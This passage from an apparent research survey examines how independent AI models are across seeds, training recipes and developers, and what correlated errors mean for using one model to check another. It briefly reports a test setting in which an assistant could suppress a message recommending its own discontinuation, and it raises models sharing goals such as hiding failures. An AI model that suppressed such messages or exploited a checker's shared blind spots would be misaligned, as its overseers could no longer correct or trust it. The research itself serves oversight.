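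Adding more models does not solve this. Benoit and colleagues prove that for n unlabelled inputs with yes-or-no answers, there can be 2n − 1 models that all fit the training data but do no better than chance, with any two agreeing on at most half of the inputs. In their experiments, going from two models to five brought no meaningful improvement. The methods succeed when the network's built-in biases make the intended rule one of the first few learned. The effect of these biases also depends on the unlabelled inputs. With one set of unlabelled pictures, a simple network reached 89 percent and a more elaborate one reached 57 percent. With another set, the simple network reached 55 percent and the elaborate one 77 percent.

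Disagreement also limits accuracy. On a yes-or-no question where two models differ, exactly one is right, so if they differ on a share d of the inputs, their average accuracy is at most 1 − d/2. Suppose the first model is right on 95 percent of inputs in a new setting, and training forces the second to differ from it on 40 percent of them. The second can then be right on at most 65 percent. Similarly, if the first run happened to learn the intended goal, a disagreement objective that works as designed gives the second run a different one.

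### Reward models trained to vary

Work on language models has mostly borrowed the idea of keeping several interpretations of the data, without an explicit penalty for agreement. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) puts many heads on one reward model and adds the output of a fixed random network to each, so the heads stay different as they train. A few labelled examples from a user then determine how much each head counts. A hundred heads add only 0.03 percent to the size of a model with 2 billion weights.

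The heads covered a limited range of preferences. When all heads counted equally, the ensemble agreed with people's judgements of harmlessness 50.9 percent of the time. Giving more weight to the heads that fitted those judgements raised agreement to 57.7 percent, while a reward model fine-tuned on harmlessness reached 73.3 percent. A developer who wants heads with very different values would therefore not get them, at least with this kind of head.

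*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes eight reward models fitted from one Llama model with 8 billion weights. The method adds them one at a time so that the share of models preferring an answer matches the share of people who preferred it. The eight models ranked replies to new prompts in clearly different ways. The method reproduces disagreements among those people, so an error they all shared would probably remain in all eight models.

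Another approach searches for inputs that reveal differences between models. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) sets up a game in which both players' objective is disagreement among an ensemble of reward models. One player produces a response, and the other constructs an alternative to compare it with. Training steers the first player away from responses on which the ensemble is easy to exploit. A search like this could find cases that a developer would not have thought of, but only where the reward models already disagree.

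### Data order and starting weights

A *curriculum*, in which the developer decides what the model sees first, is a change to the recipe, not the seed. The two-weight network shows how finely this can control the result. Suppose its developer begins with objects that are red but not round, stops when the weight on redness has reached β, and then switches to the ordinary data. The ordinary data raise the other weight twice as fast until the network fits, and the final scores are

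round blue object: 0.8 · (1 − β)

square red object: 0.2 + 0.8 · β

The preference for round objects reverses once β exceeds 0.375, well before the first stage is complete.

Early preferences often lasted in Brown and Young's maze agents too. A developer would still have to know which early examples affect the goal, and weight decay can erase their influence. Reusing a random data order that happened to work is much less promising, because a good order lost its advantage in Yang and Park's runs when the initial weights changed.

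Initial weights can also carry a deliberate preference. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, used *meta-learning*, which trains the starting point itself on many small tasks. For each task, the network takes a step from the current starting weights θ:

θ′ = θ − α · ∇L(θ; the task's training examples)

The outer training then adjusts the starting weights θ, and a separate step size α for each weight, so that the updated weights θ′ do well on other examples from the same task. After thousands of tasks, the starting weights make some solutions much easier to reach than others.

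The researchers meta-trained 430 models of four architectures. In one task, a network had to infer a rule such as "red and not striped" from a few labelled objects. With five examples, the architectures reached 64 to 73 percent accuracy after 200 steps from random starting weights, and 82 to 86 percent after one step from meta-trained weights. With 15 examples, they reached 86 to 91 percent from random weights, and all reached about 96 percent from meta-trained weights.

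The starting weights had given four quite different architectures nearly the same leanings. A developer could try the reverse and give one architecture two sets of starting weights, one meta-trained on tasks where shape is the right answer and the other on tasks where colour is. Training both on data that fit either rule should produce one model that goes by shape and one that goes by colour. However, results from a network that takes one training step per task are weak evidence of how long such a leaning would last under ordinary training, which takes many thousands of steps.

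The leanings also didn't carry over to tasks far from those used in meta-training, where every architecture failed badly. Even a modest shift could matter. When networks that had learned remainders after division by odd numbers were tested on division by even numbers, one architecture's error rose from 0.12 to 0.87. A developer who wants starting weights to determine which of two goals a model adopts would need meta-training tasks that resemble the situation where that choice arises.

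### When rerunning cannot help

The remaining control is the data sample. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask when several models trained on one dataset can be about as safe as models trained on separate ones. They study yes-or-no classification with a fixed right answer for every input, and measure the probability that all k models get a given input wrong. If one run errs on that input with probability q, k runs on k independent samples all err with probability q^k.

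Runs on the same sample can do much worse, because some errors come from the sample and not from the seed. Suppose one person in 10,000 belongs to a group that needs different treatment, and the developer draws 10,000 examples. The probability that the sample contains nobody from that group is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37 percent. If the group is missing, training with more seeds cannot supply the missing information. The developer needs about 46,000 examples to bring the probability down to 1 percent.

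Cohen and colleagues prove that this cost is sometimes unavoidable. Let n be the number of examples that suffice for a model with an error rate of at most ε, except with a small probability δ. Their theorem states that there are learning problems, each with a particular input x, for which any method that turns one sample into k such models needs at least

a constant · log(1/γ) · n examples

to keep the probability that all k fail on x below γ. The theorem assumes that the method could in principle represent the right rule, that k is less than 1/(2ε), and that δ is at most γ/(4k). With an allowed error of 1 percent, for instance, it covers fewer than 50 models.

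The proof uses a problem in which one special input looks like many others. If the special input is missing from the sample, the models can only guess which one it is. Each model can guess only a few inputs, because every wrong guess adds to its error rate, so the k models together cannot cover enough of the unseen inputs. This worst case shows that reruns cannot be relied on in general, though they may work well on a given problem.

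A second theorem gives a condition under which reruns do help. It applies when q is below one half and the learning method is *pointwise replicable*, meaning that with the seed fixed, two different samples lead to the same answer on x with probability at least 1 − ρ. Then, for at least a share 1 − √ρ of samples,

probability that all k reruns fail on x ≤ (2q + √ρ)^k

If the sample hardly affects the answer, most of the remaining variation must come from the seed, so new seeds can change the outcome even though replicability is a kind of consistency. With q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, for at least 90 percent of samples, the chance that five reruns all fail is at most 0.24 percent. The theorem gives no guarantee for the other samples. Ordinary neural network training does not necessarily satisfy the condition, and methods built to satisfy it need so much data that Cohen and colleagues recommend using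 separate samples unless replicability is itself a goal.

In these theorems, fresh data means more data from the same source, which corrects only for an unlucky sample. On a CoinRun level where the coin has moved, q and q^k are both close to 1 for any sample of the original levels, so more of those levels would not help and the developer needs data from a different source.

Dividing an existing dataset is a weak substitute even when the data source is good. Cohen and colleagues point to a proof that two models trained on separate halves of a dataset can fail together less often than one model trained on all of it fails. But earlier experiments with neural networks found that an ensemble trained on random subsets did no better than one network trained on all the data. The two results measure different things, since an ensemble can be wrong when only some of its members fail.

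### How far each change moves the errors

*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) measures several of these controls on the same scale. It compares 82 image classifiers with a standard one, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, by counting the test images on which exactly one of the two models was right. To keep differences in quality out of the main comparison, it uses only models with accuracies between 74 and 78 percent.

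| What differs from the standard model | Images on which exactly one model is right |
|---|---|
| Seed only | 8.5% |
| Training settings | 8.5–11.3% |
| Architecture | 10.3–14.7% |
| Training method, with the same images | 12.5–12.8% |
| Training data, often with the method as well | 12.5–23.0% |

If two models were each right 76 percent of the time and made independent errors, exactly one of them would be right on about 36 percent of images. Changing only the random seed produces far fewer such cases, and most changes of settings add few more. Even the most different pair shared many more errors than chance would produce.

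The overlap affected how accurate the models were when combined. Combining the standard model with a copy trained from another seed raised accuracy from 76.2 to 77.3 percent, while combining it with the most different model, which was slightly less accurate on its own, raised it to 83.4 percent. Models trained on different data also had different strengths. One trained on images paired with text was better at recognising man-made objects, while the standard model was better at recognising natural ones.

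The table counts mistakes, not goals, and its rows often reflect more than one change. A new architecture usually came with new settings, and the models at the top of the last range differed from the standard one in both data and training method. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the 23 percent a developer would get by changing the data alone.

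## Models from separate developers

The image classifiers that shared the fewest errors differed in almost everything about their training. A developer that wants that much difference between language models could pair its own model with another company's, which will normally have a different architecture, data mixture and post-training. It could also use such pairs as a baseline for judging the changes it can make alone. If models from two companies agree almost as often as two runs of one recipe, separate development adds little independence. Ghanem (2026) points out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that even models from different vendors typically share much of their training text.

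### Shared wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The answers came from two public leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford University.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | If each picked a wrong option at random |
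|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than if they had picked at random, and pairs of accurate models agreed the most. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65, though such ratings are partly subjective.

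Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used the probability that each model gives to every option. Unlike kappa, their measure distinguishes a near tie from a firm disagreement. It starts from

observed agreement = average over questions of [ sum over options of p₁(option) · p₂(option) ]

Suppose one model gives two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49. Their top answers differ, but their observed agreement is 0.4998, almost the same as the 0.5002 for two models that both give 0.49 and 0.51. The final score corrects for chance agreement in the same way as kappa does.

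The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Part of this trend could come from the measure, because two identical models score higher when they are confident than when they are unsure, and capable models may be more confident. But the trend also appeared with other measures of similarity. It was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

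Goel and colleagues had nine models grade answers from 39 models, and every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. After they accounted for the graded models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges.

### What independence would look like

Two accurate models agree often even if their errors have nothing to do with each other. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the probability that both are right or both are wrong is

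chance agreement = p₁ · p₂ + (1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂)

Two models that are each 80 percent accurate would agree on 68 percent of questions by chance (0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68), so that level of agreement is no evidence of a connection. Agreement on 84 percent would be halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

That formula treats all questions as equally hard. If half the questions are easy and both models always get them right, and each model has a 60 percent chance on each of the rest, each is still 80 percent accurate overall. They agree on every easy question and, with independent errors, on 52 percent (0.36 + 0.16) of the hard ones, which makes 76 percent overall. The simple formula predicts 68 percent, so it would show 8 points of excess agreement even though the models' errors are independent on every question.

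Wrong options also differ in how tempting they are. If one of three wrong options attracts 70 percent of wrong answers and the other two attract 15 percent each, two independent models that are both wrong will agree about 54 percent of the time. The 60 percent agreement on HELM is much closer to this than to the 33 percent expected if models chose among wrong options at random.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards with a method that exam designers use to separate the difficulty of a question from the ability of the person answering it. The model's chance of being right is

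P(right) = Φ(a · ability + d)

where Φ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, d is how easy the question is, and a is how strongly ability affects the result. Any correlation left after fitting this formula counts as excess agreement. Allowing for difficulty greatly reduced the excess on both leaderboards, and some correlations on HELM went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Nikhil Garg co-wrote both this paper and the one by Kim and colleagues.

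Goel and colleagues had concluded that question difficulty was not an important explanation for their result, because similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. Both findings can be right, because Goel and colleagues were explaining why similarity increases with capability, while Jo and colleagues were asking how much similarity is left to explain.

However, a baseline that allows for difficulty can hide real dependence, because it measures a question's difficulty by how many of the models got it wrong. If every model learned the same misconception from the same web pages, the method would count questions about it as hard and the models' shared errors as independent. Jo and colleagues prove that, for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some set of hidden question properties would make the models look independent.

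The excess correlation also depends on which models are compared. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, it nearly vanished, although these models probably have much in common. It reappeared as they added models from other companies, because the added models' answers showed that some seemingly hard questions were hard mainly for OpenAI's models. They consider the HELM results ambiguous. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the models formed two clusters that matched their developers better than their subject strengths. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some real dependence.

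The right baseline depends on what a developer wants to know. To learn whether a second model will catch the first one's mistakes, the developer needs only the rate at which both fail together, whether because a question is hard or because they learned the same misconception. To learn whether another company's model is more independent than another run of the same recipe, the developer can test both kinds of pair on the same questions, since difficulty would then raise agreement in both.

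### How much the developer matters

Kim and colleagues estimated how much shared characteristics increase how often two models agree when both are wrong. On HELM, accuracy mattered more than a shared company. Agreement rose by 2.2 percentage points when both models came from the same company, and by 13.5 points when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company added 6.6 points, a shared architecture added 7.6, and the same increase in accuracy added 5.0.

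Models from different companies may also be closely related. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much it helps if the model checking another model comes from a different family. They gave true and false claims to 15 models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion weights. They used the models' answers and also trained probes to predict from each model's internal activity whether a claim was true. The table compares pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families, using two kinds of probe.

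| Measure | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of errors, first probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False claims both accept, first probe | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Correlation of errors, second probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False claims both accept, second probe | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Crossing families reduced the correlation but barely changed how often both models accepted a false claim. The reason is in the formula for joint acceptance. If the models accept false claims at rates e₁ and e₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, then

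both accept = e₁ · e₂ + ρ · √(e₁(1 − e₁) · e₂(1 − e₂))

With both error rates at 20 percent, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint acceptance from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and halving the second model's error rate reduces joint acceptance to 6.3 percent. A developer choosing a checker may therefore gain more from a more accurate model in the same family than from a less accurate one in another family. This applies to factual mistakes. If the concern is a wrong goal, a more capable checker from the same lineage could share that goal and be better at pursuing it.

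*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) found that sharing a developer did not significantly predict how alike two models behaved, but only three of its 21 pairs appear to have shared one, so the study could easily have missed an effect. Seven models acted as simulated traders, choosing how much of an asset to buy or sell in 64 scenarios. The researchers removed the part of each choice that responded to the gap between the asset's price and its true value, then correlated what was left for each pair of models. Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike. The leftover behaviour was not necessarily a mistake, since it included reactions to price trends and analysts' views that might have been sensible.

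Ross and colleagues also tested markets populated by one model at a time, using two Claude models from Anthropic and a Gemini model from Google. When eight comments in every round said that the stated value was 25 to 30 percent too high, all three models traded on the false claim. Prices in these markets strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as they did with traders who acted at random. The same misleading comments affected models from both developers, but the comments also told the models to use the lower value, so the models may have been partly following instructions.

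### Predicting which models will fail together

If a company name says little about independence, a developer might try to predict it from how models write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected replies to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models by 20 providers. They measured how different two replies are by compressing them with a program that shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. If C(x) is the compressed length of reply x, and xy is the two replies joined together, then

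distance = [ C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y)) ] / max(C(x), C(y))

If each reply compresses to 100 bytes and the two together compress to 110, the distance is 0.1, so the second reply added little new information. If the two together compress to 180, the distance is 0.8. Replies can also look alike just because they have similar lengths and use the same letters. To remove this effect, Tieman and Markou shuffled the characters of every reply, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled distances did not predict.

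They then gave the models questions from ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs whose replies were organised more differently chose the same wrong answer less often, with an average correlation of −0.22 after accounting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The relation held on all ten benchmarks but was weak, accounting for about 5 percent of the variation. The correlation shrank to between −0.11 and −0.13 when the researchers used better measures of meaning. Pairs whose replies differed more in meaning were no less likely to choose the same wrong answer once the researchers held the compression measure fixed.

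Choosing models this way had a small practical benefit. Groups of five models picked for diverse text gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups not picked this way. Tieman and Markou describe the measure as capturing how models generate answers, but they infer this from the text alone. Two models could also organise their replies quite differently and still have the same goals.

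### Seeds and separate lineages on one scale

Chang and colleagues' study of refusals comes closest to comparing the effect of seeds with that of larger changes in language models. Changing the pretraining seed reduced the correlation to 0.81, and changing the data recipe as well reduced it only slightly further, to 0.78. They also repeated one pretraining run with its original seed, and the models built on the copies correlated at only 0.84 with each other and with those built on the original. Tiny differences in computation were apparently enough to produce almost as much variation as a new seed.

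These correlations concern which prompts a model refuses. Chang and colleagues also examined how often each model failed to refuse harmful requests overall. The recipe mattered more for this overall rate, accounting for 49 percent of the variance, compared with 32 percent for the pretraining run and 19 percent for the post-training seed. The estimates are rough, with a 95 percent interval of 12 to 70 percent for the recipe. Even so, a developer who looked only at the correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 could underestimate how much a new recipe changes a model's overall tendencies.

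All 25 recipes used the same architecture and the same safety training, and the models had only 1 billion weights. Models from separate developers differ in much more, so 0.78 does not estimate how closely they would agree.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, place partly shared training on the same scale as separate runs. They trained small character-level models that shared the first part of a run and then saw the remaining data in different orders. With s as the shared fraction of training, the fraction of the usual disagreement between seeds that was lost came to about

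0.857 · s^0.445

Two runs that share the first tenth of training disagree about 31 percent less than fully separate runs, and two that share half disagree 63 percent less. Independence therefore falls quickly at first, and a developer who branches late to save compute would lose much of it. Nardo's kinship measure counts shared steps in proportion, so it would give two models that share half their training a score of only 0.5.

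Disagreement between separate runs also shrank as models grew. In the Pythia family, it was proportional to the number of weights raised to the power −0.138, so a tenfold increase in size would reduce it by about 27 percent. Both separate runs and models from separate developers seem to become more alike as models advance, but the studies use different measures, so they cannot show whether the difference in similarity between the two kinds of pair is narrowing.

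None of these language-model studies is as broad as the comparison of 82 image classifiers, and none tests seeds, variants of one base model and models from separate developers together. Their figures are not directly comparable. A correlation of 0.81 between refusal patterns and one of 0.26 between factual mistakes measure different behaviour on different questions, so they do not show that separate families are three times as independent as separate seeds.

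### Preferences instead of mistakes

Nearly all the evidence on models from separate developers concerns their wrong answers, which don't establish whether the models share goals. Two models could make different mistakes in chemistry but both prefer to hide their failures, or they could make the same mistakes and have different aims. In one of the few comparisons of values across companies, the Llama reward models favoured freedom and the Gemma reward models favoured love.

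*Utility Engineering* (2025) compares preferences more broadly. It summarises each model's preferences as utilities, which are numbers representing how much the model values different outcomes. The utilities of larger models were more similar to each other, including across different classes of model, and the paper suggests overlapping pretraining data as a cause. Noise could also explain some of the increase, because if small models answer less consistently, their measured preferences will look less similar. Stated preferences also don't meet the behavioural test for goals, because a model can express a preference without acting on it.

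*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, examined how 23 models acted in 11 simulated settings where they could go against people's wishes. In one setting, an assistant that sorted an executive's messages could suppress one that recommended discontinuing the assistant. The researchers independently varied 12 features of these settings, such as whether the AI's goal conflicted with people's goals, and collected over 600,000 samples. More capable models tended to respond more strongly to goal conflicts, but individual models varied substantially.

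That design could help distinguish a goal from a one-off response, since it shows whether a model's behavior changes when the stakes for its supposed goal change. But Järviniemi and colleagues grouped the models by capability, not by developer, and did not compare repeated training runs. Measuring how much independence a separate developer adds would require presenting the same choices to models from several training runs at each of at least two developers.
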